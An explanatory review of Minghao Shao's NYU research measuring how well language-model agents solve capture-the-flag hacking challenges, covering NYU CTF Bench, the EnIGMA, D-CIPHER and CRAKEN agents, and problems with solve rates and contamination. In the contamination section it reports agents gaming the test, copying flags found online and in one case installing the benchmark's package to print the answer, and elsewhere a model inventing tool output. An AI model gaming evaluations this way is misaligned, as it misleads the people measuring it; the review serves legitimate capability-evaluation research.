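# Minghao Shao's research on how well language models solve offensive cybersecurity challenges

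## Minghao Shao's research and the capture-the-flag challenge as a test

Minghao Shao is a PhD candidate in computer science at New York University (NYU) who studies how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hack. He and his collaborators measure this with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into, decodes or analyses something to recover a hidden string, the flag. Since 2024 the group has compared models with human contestants, published a standard set of 200 challenges, and built several agents, which are language models that repeatedly issue commands, read the results and decide what to do next.

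Shao earned a bachelor's degree in computer science with artificial intelligence at the University of Nottingham in 2020 and a master's degree at NYU in 2023, according to his NYU Center for Cybersecurity profile, *Minghao Shao*. He then moved to NYU Abu Dhabi for a joint doctorate with the NYU Tandon School of Engineering in Brooklyn. Muhammad Shafique advises him in Abu Dhabi and Ramesh Karri at Tandon. In 2025 he won a Google PhD Fellowship in Privacy, Safety, and Security, which provides a yearly stipend and a mentor at Google. NYU Abu Dhabi reported 255 fellows that year. According to NYU Tandon's *Building Smarter, Safer AI*, Shafique nominated him and Karri recommended him. Shao also works on AI-aided chip design. In *VeriLeaky* (2025), for example, the researchers trained a model further on confidential circuit designs and found that up to 46.52% of the code it then generated resembled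 the originals.

### The papers, 2024 to 2026

Nearly all of the hacking papers have many authors, and Shao shares first authorship on eight of the nine described here. In the first, *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, from February 2024, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested six models on puzzles from a student competition and compared the results with human scores. That June, in *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) released the set of 200 challenges and a simple single agent, the baseline agent, which later papers use for comparison.

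Three more elaborate agents followed. EnIGMA gives a model text versions of interactive tools such as debuggers. Shao co-authored that paper but was not a lead author. The team presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, about a year after doing the research (NYU Tandon, 2025). *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, February 2025) divides the work among several cooperating agents. *CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi and colleagues, May 2025) adds a searchable library of writeups, which are published explanations of how someone solved a challenge.

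From August 2025, the papers turn to how agents' performance is measured. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) graded the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, February 2026) gave an agent 40 vulnerable web services at once and let it choose its targets, whereas earlier tests had presented one known target at a time. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, March 2026) described how to run contests in which people and models work together. The latest paper, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026), examined the records of more than 1,400 attempts to find out where each flag had come from.

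### The capture-the-flag challenge

Capture-the-flag contests are named after the outdoor game in which teams steal each other's flags. They began in the 1990s at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and universities and companies now use them for training. In an attack-defence contest, teams protect their own systems while attacking those of others. In a Jeopardy-style contest, named after the quiz show, they solve separate puzzles for points. Shao's papers use Jeopardy-style puzzles because each one can run on its own and has a single right answer.

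Many of the puzzles come from CSAW, NYU's annual Cybersecurity Awareness Week. Nasir Memon, an NYU computer science professor, founded it in 2003 as a small local event, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Inside CSAW, a Massive Student-Led Cybersecurity Competition*. Students run it, and by 2024 more than 3,000 people were entering the preliminary round. CSAW is useful to researchers because it has years of challenges that people wrote for a real contest and a scoreboard that records how human teams did on them. Since 2023 it has also hosted a competition, which Shao and his colleagues organise, where teams solve challenges with the help of language models.

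Most challenges fall into six categories. The examples below all come from the 2023 qualifying round, which Shao and colleagues used for the February 2024 study.

| Category | What the solver works on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Weak or misused encryption | "mental-poker": predict a server's random numbers, beat it at poker and decrypt the flag |
| Forensics | Files and network recordings that hide data | "1black0white": turn a list of numbers into a QR code that contains the flag |
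| Binary exploitation ("pwn") | Memory and logic errors in compiled programs | "puffin": overfill a program's input so that the excess changes a neighbouring value |
| Reverse engineering ("rev") | Compiled programs without their source code | "rebug 1": work out that any 12-character input makes the program print the flag |
| Web | Flaws in websites and their servers | "philanthropy": find images on a site that expose an administrator's login |
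| Miscellaneous | Anything else, often newer technology | "linear_aggressor": query a small prediction model until its answers reveal the numbers inside it, which contain the flag |

### One run, step by step

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the agent framework, turns that text into action. Udeshi and colleagues describe the usual loop. In each pass, called a round, the framework sends the model the whole conversation so far, and the model replies with some reasoning and a choice of action. The framework then carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation.

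In the February 2024 study, the model had six tools. It could run a command in a Linux container (a sealed-off virtual workspace), create a file there, check a flag, or give up. The other two tools ran Ghidra, a program that translates compiled software back into readable code. Shao and colleagues offered the Ghidra tools only for binary exploitation and reverse engineering, because in other categories the model used them needlessly, for instance by trying to decompile a script that was already readable. They added the give-up tool to save money, after finding that a stuck model kept producing reworded statements that it was stuck.

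The paper includes one complete run, in which GPT-4 solved a reverse engineering challenge called "baby's third" in 22 seconds on 27 January 2024.

1. The framework sent a prompt. It told the model to act as a skilled security professional, gave the format of the flag, and described the challenge: a reverse engineering problem worth 50 points, with a program file and a short readme.
2. The model ran a command to identify the program file. The answer came back that it was a compiled 64-bit Linux program, so its source code was not directly readable.
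3. The model called the two Ghidra tools on the program's main function and received a reconstruction of the code.
4. The reconstruction showed a program that asks for a password, compares the user's entry with a fixed string, and prints either "Correct!" or "Access denied." The fixed string was in the format of a flag.
5. The model submitted that string to the flag-checking tool, which confirmed it. The framework then ended the run.

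No person intervened in these experiments. When a model paused for input, the framework sent a stock reply telling it to proceed using its best judgment.

"Baby's third" is about as easy as CTF challenges get. The flag is stored in the program as ordinary text, and the solver only has to look in the right place with the right tool. In "unlimited subway", from the same contest, the solver has to reverse engineer a program, make it leak a secret value that protects its memory, and then use that value in a second attack that redirects the program to the function that prints the flag. An error at any stage leaves the solver with nothing to submit. The two challenges count equally when a researcher reports the number solved, although they were worth 50 and 92 points respectively at the end of the contest. The contest lowered a challenge's value as more teams solved it.

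### Why researchers use the test

Step 5 is much of the appeal, because a program can check the answer by comparing two strings, without a human grader. Flags are long and follow a fixed format, so an accidental match is very unlikely. Finding the flag also takes more than knowing facts about security. In the NYU CTF Bench paper, Shao and colleagues contrast these challenges with multiple-choice exams such as MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. A CTF solver has to plan several steps and carry them out on a computer, using the decompilers, debuggers and command lines that human contestants use. The containers also keep the attack away from real systems.

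The same paper cites outside interest in the results, including from OpenAI, in its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities, and from government bodies in the United States and Britain. But Meet Udeshi, who co-wrote most of these papers, told NYU Tandon that CTFs are very good simulations, not the actual problems a practitioner would face.

### What a solve rate measures

Researchers usually report a solve rate, the share of challenges in which the agent found the correct flag. The rate means little unless they also report the test conditions.

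The number of attempts alone can change the solve rate a great deal. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^*k*, which is 20% for one try, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Extra tries do nothing for a challenge the agent can never solve and very little for one it nearly always solves, so the gain depends on how many borderline challenges the test set contains.

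Shao's papers differ in how many attempts they allow at each challenge. The February 2024 study ran each challenge ten times. For NYU CTF Bench, the team made five attempts and counted a challenge as solved if any of them succeeded. The August 2025 study counted only first attempts, a measure known as pass@1. *Agentic on Cybersecurity and LLM-Aided EDA*, a poster on Shao's doctoral work (Shafique, Karri and Shao, 2026), compares EnIGMA on one attempt with the baseline agent on five. The extra attempts favour the baseline, so in this respect at least, the comparison understates any lead EnIGMA has.

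The budget also affects the results. For D-CIPHER, Udeshi and colleagues allowed $3 of model use per challenge, and the CRAKEN team and Milner and colleagues kept the same cap. A dollar cap allows fewer rounds with an expensive model than with a cheap one. Its effect also depends on what a model does when stuck. In the D-CIPHER tests, most runs with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended because the money ran out, while the other models mostly gave up. A larger budget might therefore have raised Claude's score and left the others' about the same. It is unclear whether Claude's gain would have been large, because successful runs took fewer rounds than failed ones. Udeshi and colleagues suggest that the system may solve only the easier challenges, or that it may succeed only when it finds the right path early.

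The studies also used different rules for ending a run and counting a challenge as solved. In the February 2024 study, a run ended when the model found the flag, gave up, filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or passed 30 rounds. NYU CTF Bench gave each model 48 hours, as in the contest. D-CIPHER let a run continue after a wrong submission. It also counted a challenge as solved if the correct flag appeared anywhere in the conversation, even when no agent submitted it, because only one agent could submit flags and the others sometimes failed to pass them on. A stricter rule applied to the same runs could give a lower score.

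A solve rate doesn't count wrong answers. In the CTFExplorer tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reported 13 flags, 11 of them correct, while DeepSeek V4 Pro reported 8, all correct. Rani and colleagues therefore gave precision, the share of submitted flags that were correct, alongside the share of targets solved. Someone who has to act on an agent's findings may care about precision as much as the solve rate.

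A correct flag does not prove that the agent carried out the exploit. Milner and colleagues cite an experiment by another group in which web search raised one agent's solve rate from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the submitted flags came from solutions that people had posted online. In their own audit of six models and 240 challenges, the records showed a real exploit behind 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the test set. For many of the rest, the model had worked out the flag in its written reasoning without running an attack, rather than taking a shortcut. Two language models assigned most of the labels, which depend on judgment. Security researchers who checked a sample of 92 runs agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the exploit was missing.

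The audit found no easy way to make the distinction. Searching a program file for readable text, for example, may be proper analysis, or it may turn up a flag left exposed. In "baby's third" the search was the intended solution. A reviewer needs the full record of the run to tell the cases apart. The correct flag is the only criterion of success in CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025*, but the rules also require entrants to submit their agent's complete log. In the contest for teams working with language models, Xi and colleagues gave no points for a challenge if the record showed the right flag but not how the team had reached it.

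## Models compared with human contestants, and NYU CTF Bench

### The February 2024 study

For the February 2024 study, Shao and colleagues tested models on 26 of the 37 challenges from the 2023 CSAW qualifying round, in which people had already competed. They excluded one challenge that needed a model that could read images, one that required access to the chat service Discord, and nine on incident response, which they considered too dependent on human involvement.

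The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude, Bard, DeepSeek Coder and Mixtral. Their results are now outdated. In July 2026, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer reported in *Beyond Success Rate* that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from other contests.

Shao and colleagues tested five of the models with a human in the loop. A person pasted the challenge into the chat, ran the code the model wrote and reported any errors. Three wrong outputs in a row counted as a failure. The models could not reach the web challenges this way. The team gives results for 21 challenges, of which ChatGPT solved 11, Claude 6 and Bard 2, while DeepSeek Coder did about as well as Claude. Models often explained the right approach and then wrote code that didn't work. Sometimes a small hint was enough. In "circles", a cryptography puzzle whose flag is inside an encrypted image, DeepSeek Coder failed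 until the tester asked it to generate an image with its Python code.

Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mixtral went through the automated workflow, with ten runs per challenge. GPT-4 solved 12 of the 26 challenges, GPT-3.5 solved 6 and Mixtral solved 5. None of them solved any of the cryptography challenges. GPT-4 gave up or returned no solution in 37% of its failures, gave a wrong flag in 29% and misused the command line in 25%. Faulty code accounted for 19% of Mixtral's failures and 6% of GPT-4's.

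CSAW's November 2023 contest for people working with models had given the same 26 challenges to eight student teams of one to three members. Teams could look things up and use other security tools, but the solution had to come from the model, and they had to submit the conversation as proof. All eight chose ChatGPT. They solved 12, 10, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 challenges, an average of just over six.

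GPT-4 on its own therefore matched the best team. This is only weak evidence that people added nothing, because the rules stopped the students from relying on their own skills and GPT-4 could attempt each challenge ten times from scratch. In cryptography, where GPT-4 solved nothing, three of the teams had six solves in total.

### Did GPT-4 beat the average contestant?

Shao and colleagues also compared the automated runs with the ordinary contest, in which 1,176 teams took part. They recalculated each team's score on the 26 challenges and worked out where the models would have placed.

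| | Challenges solved | Points | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 | 1,319 | 135th |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 235 | 588th |
| Mixtral | 5 | 210 | 613th |
| Human teams, mean | 6.7 | 587 | – |
| Human teams, median | not given | 225 | – |
| Best human team | not given | 5,967 | 1st |

The paper gives the human mean as six challenges, but its total of 7,920 correct answers works out to 6.7 per team. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 outperformed 88.5% of human players and that the best automated model did better than the average participant. There are three reasons to be cautious about these conclusions.

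The models had ten runs at each challenge. The paper gives the share of successful runs in every category except forensics, which is enough to estimate how many challenges each model would have solved with one run at each. Across the other 24 challenges, GPT-4 succeeded in about 76 of 240 runs, so it would have solved about 7.6 challenges on average. The two forensics challenges could add at most two more. The same calculation gives 4.6 for GPT-3.5 and 2.5 for Mixtral. With one run at each challenge, GPT-4 would still be ahead of the average team, though by much less, and GPT-3.5 would be slightly behind even if it solved both forensics challenges every time.

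It is debatable whether the single-run or ten-run figure is fairer. A human team can also keep trying all weekend, and an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked may not care how many failed. But a team learns from its mistakes, whereas each of the ten runs started from nothing. The single-run figure better measures what GPT-4 could do in one sitting.

The human average was also easy to beat. pwn.college's *CSAW Quals CTF 2024* describes the contest as entry-level, for students trying to break into security as well as more experienced people who want practice. The easier half of the study's challenges, the 13 with the lowest point values, were worth 652 points altogether, about three times the median team's 225. Some teams may have earned nothing, since pwn.college says 1,096 teams scored at least one point in 2023, 80 fewer than the number in the comparison. The best team scored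 5,967 of a possible 6,455 points. GPT-4 scored 1,319, so it must have solved at least two of the 13 more valuable challenges.

Finally, the human teams divided their weekend among all 37 challenges, but their recalculated scores excluded the eleven that the study left out. GPT-4 would probably have ranked lower on the real scoreboard, since it could not have attempted some of those eleven. *CSAW '23 Qualifiers Writeup*, a contestant's account, reports that 2,834 points earned 103rd place on that scoreboard.

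The result supports the narrower claim that GPT-4, given repeated attempts, did better than most teams in an introductory contest on the challenges that suited an automated test. It was far behind the strong teams.

### Building NYU CTF Bench

Twenty-six challenges from one weekend are too few to compare models in detail. For NYU CTF Bench, Shao and colleagues collected 568 challenges from CSAW contests between 2011 and 2023. By publication, they had validated 200 of them, 125 from qualifying rounds and 75 from finals, all from 2017 or later.

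Old challenges can break. One from 2017 may depend on a version of a program that no longer installs, or on a server that CSAW has since switched off. The team therefore checked by hand that each challenge was still solvable and that a solver could connect to its server, if it had one. They then packaged the servers as prebuilt Docker containers with the old software versions each challenge needs, so researchers can start them without building them.

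Every challenge comes with a metadata file. The framework shows the model the name, description, network address and list of supplied files from it, but hides the correct flag. It also hides source code and other material that human contestants would not have received. Shao and colleagues say a separate set of 55 challenges is available for developing agents, so that researchers need not tune a system on the 200 used to test it.

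### First results

The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3, Mixtral and LLaMA 3, giving each model five attempts at each challenge. They published percentages for each category but no overall totals. Converting the percentages back into whole challenges gives the following counts.

| Category | Challenges | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 52 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reverse engineering | 51 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
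| Binary exploitation | 39 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Web | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forensics | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **200** | **10 (5%)** | **8 (4%)** | **8 (4%)** |

Mixtral and LLaMA 3 solved none. GPT-4 solved the most, but its lead of two challenges out of 200 is too small to show that it was better at hacking. Shao and colleagues state in the published version's checklist that they ran no significance tests because of the cost of running the models.

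GPT-4 gave up in 38% of its failures. Wrong answers and running out of rounds each accounted for about 25%. Claude 3 gave up in 53% of its failures and ran out of rounds in 43%, and it almost never gave a wrong answer.

The researchers also read 31 conversations from one web challenge, "smug-dino", in which the solver has to smuggle a hidden request past a web server. The site has a hint page that names the type of attack, but only for players who first identify the server software. The agents almost never got the hint, and they often fell back on standard scanning tools after failing to get it. GPT-4 still found the flag in 47% of its runs, working out the attack from the server's headers and redirects.

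The paper compares the three models that solved any challenges with human teams in four contests, the qualifiers and finals of 2022 and 2023. Models beat the median human score in two of the twelve comparisons. GPT-4 scored 300 points against a median of 225 in the 2023 qualifier, and Claude 3 scored 1,500 against 1,321 in the 2022 final. No model beat the mean in any contest, and all three scored zero in the 2023 final. A single challenge can be worth 500 points, so Claude 3's 1,500 could have come from three solves. The paper's median human score for the 2022 qualifier may be wrong, because 884 is also the number of teams it lists for that contest.

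### Two scores for the same contest

GPT-4 scored 1,319 points on the 2023 qualifier in the February study but 300 in the benchmark paper, published four months later. GPT-3.5's score fell from 235 to zero. The human mean and median are the same in both papers, so the difference comes from the models' results.

Several things changed between the two studies. The benchmark contains 22 challenges from that qualifier, although the paper compares the models with human scores on 26. The team allowed five attempts, down from ten. The rules for success may also have become stricter. In February the framework accepted a correct flag anywhere in the model's output, whereas the benchmark team counted a run as a failure if the model did not use the flag-checking tool correctly. The framework also changed, and it's unclear whether both studies used the same version of GPT-4.

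The four missing challenges cannot explain the whole drop. One was a cryptography puzzle, and GPT-4 had solved none of those. Another was worth 10 points, and the remaining two were binary exploitation challenges worth at most 913 points together. Even if GPT-4 had solved both of these in February, losing them and the 10-point challenge would explain at most 923 of the 1,019 points it lost.

Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation. In February, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral each succeeded in 35% of their runs on the six reverse engineering challenges. The benchmark includes all six, and both models failed all 30 attempts, five per challenge. They failed even on "baby's first", a short Python script with the flag written in it. If the earlier success rate still held and the runs were independent, the chance of one model failing all 30 would be at most 0.65^30, or less than one in 400,000.

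The gap seems more likely to come from a change in the software, a stricter way of counting or a reporting error, but neither paper explains it. In the benchmark paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the uneven scores across contests to task complexity, differences in difficulty and randomness in the models' answers, but they do not discuss their earlier result for the same contest. Until someone reruns both set-ups, neither 1,319 nor 300 is a reliable estimate of GPT-4's ability. Comparing scores across the two frameworks would also be unsafe, even for the same model.

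### Limits of the test set

Every challenge comes from CSAW, so the benchmark reflects the habits of one group of student organisers. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are uneven. Cryptography and reverse engineering make up just over half of the set, while forensics has only 15 challenges, so one solve changes the forensics score by almost seven percentage points. An agent that is good at reverse engineering will score higher overall than an equally capable one that specialises in forensics. Incident response is missing because the team had not finished validating those challenges.

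Points are a rough guide to difficulty. According to the benchmark paper, they reflect the challenge writers' subjective judgment, but in the 2023 qualifier they also depended on how many teams had solved each challenge. The two papers also list different values for some challenges, such as "rebug 1", which is worth 50 points in one and 75 in the other.

Some challenges may not work. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) examined a copy of the benchmark with 210 challenges and found apparent problems in 26, such as missing container files or links to addresses that no longer existed. They repaired 11, could not recover 10, and left the other five alone because those only looked odd, for instance because they contained decoy flags. This is hard to reconcile with the original team's statement that it had checked every challenge by hand, although the two groups may have used different versions.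 Ten unsolvable challenges would matter for an agent that solved nearly everything else, but they make little difference when the best model solves 5%.

### Have the models seen the answers?

Writeups for many of the benchmark's challenges are online, so training data drawn from a large part of the internet may well include solutions to them. Researchers call this contamination. It differs from looking up the answer during the test, which an agent can do only if it has internet access.

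Looking up answers is the easier problem to demonstrate. Lee and colleagues counted 71 attempts to cheat in the logs of the web search experiment mentioned earlier, which ran D-CIPHER on this benchmark. Of these, 63 involved copying a flag directly. In one case the agent installed the benchmark's own Python package and printed the answer.

Contamination is harder to detect, because a model can use a solution it has read without mentioning the source. Shao and colleagues found five public solutions to "smug-dino" on GitHub. None of the agents mentioned them, but that doesn't rule out contamination.

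Lee and colleagues tried to measure the effect by entering agents in five contests in July and August 2025, while the challenges were still new. They ran three models in two agent frameworks, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with three attempts per challenge. The average solve rate was 6.3% in the live contests and 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. All six combinations of model and framework had solve rates at least twice as high on the old challenges.

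The comparison is weakened by the possibility that the live contests were harder. Lee and colleagues checked this using the weights that the website CTFtime assigns to contests based on participation and community votes. The live events averaged 39.6 and the CSAW events 31.6. The researchers consider these averages broadly comparable, but a difference in this direction could produce the same result without any contamination. They call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

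They also ran D-CIPHER on the benchmark with an added instruction not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge. Across two models, the number of solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They take this as a sign that many of the original solves relied on memory. The evidence is not strong, because a model cannot necessarily ignore what it has learned when told to, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge. The drop could also be partly chance.

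Other studies found less evidence of memorisation. *AICrypto* (2025) split 150 cryptography challenges into 85 with official solutions online and 65 without. The models did no better on the first group, and tended to do worse. This is evidence against a large benefit from published solutions, though contestants may have published unofficial solutions to the other 65, and organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges. In Milner and colleagues' August 2026 audit of agents' records, 127 of the 1,056 recovered flags first appeared in a model's reasoning. Human reviewers examined all 127 and judged that the model had recalled only nine from training. That rules out widespread memorisation of the flags themselves, at least on the four test sets used. It is weaker evidence about remembered methods, because a model that recalls a writeup and then carries out the attack step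 by step would look like one that worked it out.

Memorisation can be a serious problem in security tests. Kassianik and colleagues asked models to answer a set of questions about a simulated break-in, public since 2017, without seeing any of the evidence. GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. Some of those answers may have been guessable, but the spread suggests that contamination could distort the ranking of models as well as their scores. Lee and colleagues, however, found that models ranked in the same order on old and new challenges.

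Contamination is a smaller worry for the 2024 results. GPT-4 solved only 5% of NYU CTF Bench, so any solutions it had memorized helped it little. The February study is also less exposed than the benchmark, because the contest took place in September 2023 and the version of GPT-4 in its published log dates from that November, which left little time for writeups to reach the training data. The risk is greater with newer models, so later agents' much higher scores on the benchmark are harder to interpret.

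It may also grow because developers now deliberately train models on writeups. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a collection of 6,188 writeups from 543 contests between 2017 and 2025. Training on it raised one model's solve rate by 13.1 percentage points across three standard CTF test sets. The collection comes from CTFtime, which also hosts solutions to some NYU CTF Bench challenges. The survey calls for standard ways to keep training and test challenges separate.

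Researchers have proposed two ways to make the tests more resistant to memorised solutions. *Capture the Flags* (2026) presents a tool that rewrites a Python challenge, for example by renaming variables or adding comments, so that the same attack still works. This can expose a model that relies on a puzzle's familiar wording, but not one that remembers the method. Lee and colleagues recommend relying mainly on live contests and treating fixed sets such as NYU CTF Bench as secondary. New challenges protect best against memorisation, but a live contest lasts only a couple of days, so the researchers could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error, and another team cannot test a later model under the same conditions.

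## Controlled comparisons of agent designs: EnIGMA, D-CIPHER and CRAKEN

Between June 2024 and May 2025, the best solve rate that Shao and his co-authors reported on NYU CTF Bench rose from 5% to 22%. They introduced three agent frameworks in that time, but the language models inside them also improved. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to change either the framework or the model and hold the other fixed. The papers contain several such experiments, though few are free of confounds.

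### EnIGMA: interactive tools

The baseline agent shows the model a command's output only after the command finishes. That works badly with a debugger, which pauses a running program, lets the user inspect its memory and waits for further instructions. Udeshi and colleagues saw a similar problem when Gemini 1.5 Flash opened an interactive reverse engineering tool and then sent the tool's internal commands to the ordinary command line, where they did not work.

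The EnIGMA team started from SWE-agent, an agent for software engineering. They added text interfaces for debugging programs and connecting to a challenge's server, examples of how to use the tools, and a model that summarises long output. Shao told NYU Tandon that the team also created a system for loading challenges into the model.

The team tested EnIGMA on 390 challenges from four benchmarks. According to NYU Tandon, it solved more than three times as many as previous agents. The researchers also identified "soliloquizing", a fault in which the model invents a tool's output instead of waiting for the real result. An invented flag would fail the check, but a model that acts on an invented server reply can waste the rest of the run.

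### D-CIPHER: dividing the work

D-CIPHER has no special interactive tools. It divides each challenge among three kinds of agent, each with its own instructions, tools and conversation.

1. The auto-prompter explores the challenge for up to five rounds and writes a prompt describing the problem and a possible approach.
2. The planner starts from that prompt. It can run commands but has no tools for creating files or decompiling programs, which discourages it from solving the challenge alone. After some exploration, it makes a plan and delegates the first task.
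3. The framework pauses the planner and starts an executor, which has the full tools but sees only its own task. When the executor finishes, it returns a summary and the framework shuts it down.
4. The planner reads the summary, revises the plan and delegates the next task to a new executor. This continues until the planner submits the correct flag, gives up or runs out of rounds, or the agents have together spent $3.

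Short, separate conversations keep each agent on its task, but information can get lost between them. In "collision_course", a cryptography challenge that Udeshi and colleagues ran with GPT-4o, each new D-CIPHER executor had to re-examine files from the previous one, which eventually led to errors. EnIGMA solved that challenge with a single agent and better tools for reading long files. In "gibberish_check", a reverse engineering challenge run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER's planner passed information along properly and the system succeeded, while EnIGMA guessed at flags.

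### Newer models or better designs?

Udeshi and colleagues reran the baseline agent with newer models and tested D-CIPHER with and without its parts. They took EnIGMA's solve rates from the earlier paper. These are the results on the 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench.

| Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent, rerun | 13.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| EnIGMA, copied | 13.5% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
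| D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| D-CIPHER without the planner | 14.0% | 9.0% | – |
| D-CIPHER without the auto-prompter | 22.0% | 9.5% | – |

The baseline agent's best score was 5% with GPT-4 in 2024 and 13% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the rerun. A newer model in the same simple agent therefore accounts for 8 of the 14 points between 5% and D-CIPHER's 19%, or 8 of the 17 points between 5% and 22%. Changes to the agent's software probably explain little of this 8-point gain, because GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored only 6% in the rerun. The number of attempts may matter more. The original 5% came from five attempts per challenge, but the description of the later experiments doesn't include the number of attempts in the rerun. If the rerun allowed fewer, the newer model contributed more than 8 points.

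The copied figures make EnIGMA harder to judge. Udeshi and colleagues used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the EnIGMA team worked around the middle of that year and probably used an earlier one. The baseline agent may therefore have nearly tied with EnIGMA because it had a better Claude, not because EnIGMA's tools were useless. The newer version may also explain why the baseline agent solved 38% of the 50 HackTheBox challenges and EnIGMA 26%. GPT-4 Turbo allows a fairer comparison, since the version in the rerun dates from April 2024 and may be the one that EnIGMA used. With that model, the baseline agent solved 12 challenges, D-CIPHER 13 and EnIGMA 14.

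D-CIPHER's planner seems useful. Without it, Claude solved 28 challenges instead of 38, and GPT-4o solved 18 instead of 21. The auto-prompter's value is more doubtful, because Claude solved 44 challenges without it rather than 38. Most of the difference came from binary exploitation, where the count rose from 5 to 11. In "unlimited subway", the auto-prompter kept running into errors and failed to write a useful prompt. In another challenge, misleading encoded text sent it in the wrong direction. In "bigboy", it wrote a correct and detailed plan but the planner still failed, which may have been bad luck.

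Udeshi and colleagues conclude that the auto-prompter helps in most cases, but the solve counts give this little support. With the auto-prompter, GPT-4o solved two more challenges on NYU CTF Bench and Claude solved one more on Cybench, but Claude solved six fewer on NYU CTF Bench. Solved challenges cost less with the auto-prompter, averaging $0.52 instead of $0.74 for Claude on NYU CTF Bench. But these averages exclude failed runs, and the $0.74 may be higher because the extra challenges Claude solved without the auto-prompter were expensive.

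### Is D-CIPHER better than EnIGMA?

EnIGMA scored 13.5% and D-CIPHER 19.0%, probably with different versions of Claude. Their budgets were the same: *Cyber-Zero* (2025) gives EnIGMA's as $3 per challenge, which matches D-CIPHER's. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* treats the two scores as directly comparable and attributes the gap to D-CIPHER's three-agent design, but D-CIPHER did better with two kinds of agent than with three.

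Lee and colleagues found the opposite order in an independent test for their contamination study. They ran both frameworks on 180 of the benchmark's challenges, with the same models, the same budget and three attempts each. EnIGMA solved 35 challenges to D-CIPHER's 26 with GPT-4.1, 31 to 23 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 22 to 19 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This comparison is also inconclusive. EnIGMA's 12.2% with Claude was close to its original score, but D-CIPHER's score fell from 19.0% to 10.6% despite the extra attempts. Lee and colleagues had to adapt both frameworks to their own software, and D-CIPHER had more infrastructure and execution failures. They also counted only submitted flags, which is stricter than D-CIPHER's original scoring rule and may have excluded flags that never reached its planner.

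### CRAKEN: looking up writeups

CRAKEN keeps D-CIPHER's three kinds of agent and adds retrieval. Whenever the planner delegates a task, the framework searches a library for relevant knowledge and gives the executor a hint.

1. A model turns the task into a search query, and the framework fetches matching documents.
2. The model grades the documents for relevance. If they are irrelevant, it rewrites the query and searches again.
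3. The model writes a hint from the documents and checks that they support it. If they don't, it tries again.
4. The model checks whether the hint answers the query. If it does, the executor receives it. Otherwise the model rewrites the query and repeats the process, up to a limit, after which the executor gets no hint.

Only 43.8% of the retrieved documents passed the relevance check, and 72.7% of the hints failed the check against their sources. In most of the experiments, the same model wrote and graded the hints, so the grading may have missed some mistakes.

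The main library contains 1,298 writeups. Shao and colleagues excluded all CSAW writeups, so CRAKEN could not look up solutions to the test challenges and had to apply lessons from other contests. One challenge, "macrypto", uses a faulty version of the RC4 cipher. The hint described puzzles in which a cipher had reused the same stream of secret values, which let attackers cancel out the stream. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then solved the challenge, which no other agent in the paper's comparison had done.

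| Model | D-CIPHER | CRAKEN | Change in challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 21.0% | +4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5% | 18.5% | +2 |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 11.5% | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.5% | 11.5% | −4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.0% | 2.0% | −2 |

Shao and colleagues emphasise that three of the five models improved, but the five models together solved 129 out of 1,000 challenges with CRAKEN, compared with 127 out of 1,000 with D-CIPHER. They also suggest that stronger models benefit more from retrieval, but GPT-4.1, the third strongest with D-CIPHER, solved four fewer challenges with CRAKEN.

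The choice of library may affect CRAKEN's performance. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CRAKEN solved 21.0% of challenges using writeups, 17.5% using 4,656 code snippets, 16.0% using 135 attack scripts and 15.5% using all three libraries. D-CIPHER, which has no library, solved 19.0%. The researchers conclude that step-by-step accounts give the best guidance and that carelessly mixing sources lowers performance. Both conclusions are plausible, but they rest on one score per library.

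CRAKEN reached its highest score, 22.0%, with graph-based retrieval. This version also stores the writeups as a network of linked facts, so a search can follow connections such as the one between a cipher and its known weaknesses. It solved two more challenges than the version with ordinary retrieval. The category scores show that it solved at least five challenges the other version missed and missed at least three the other version solved. Reverse engineering was the only category in which it solved fewer challenges overall.

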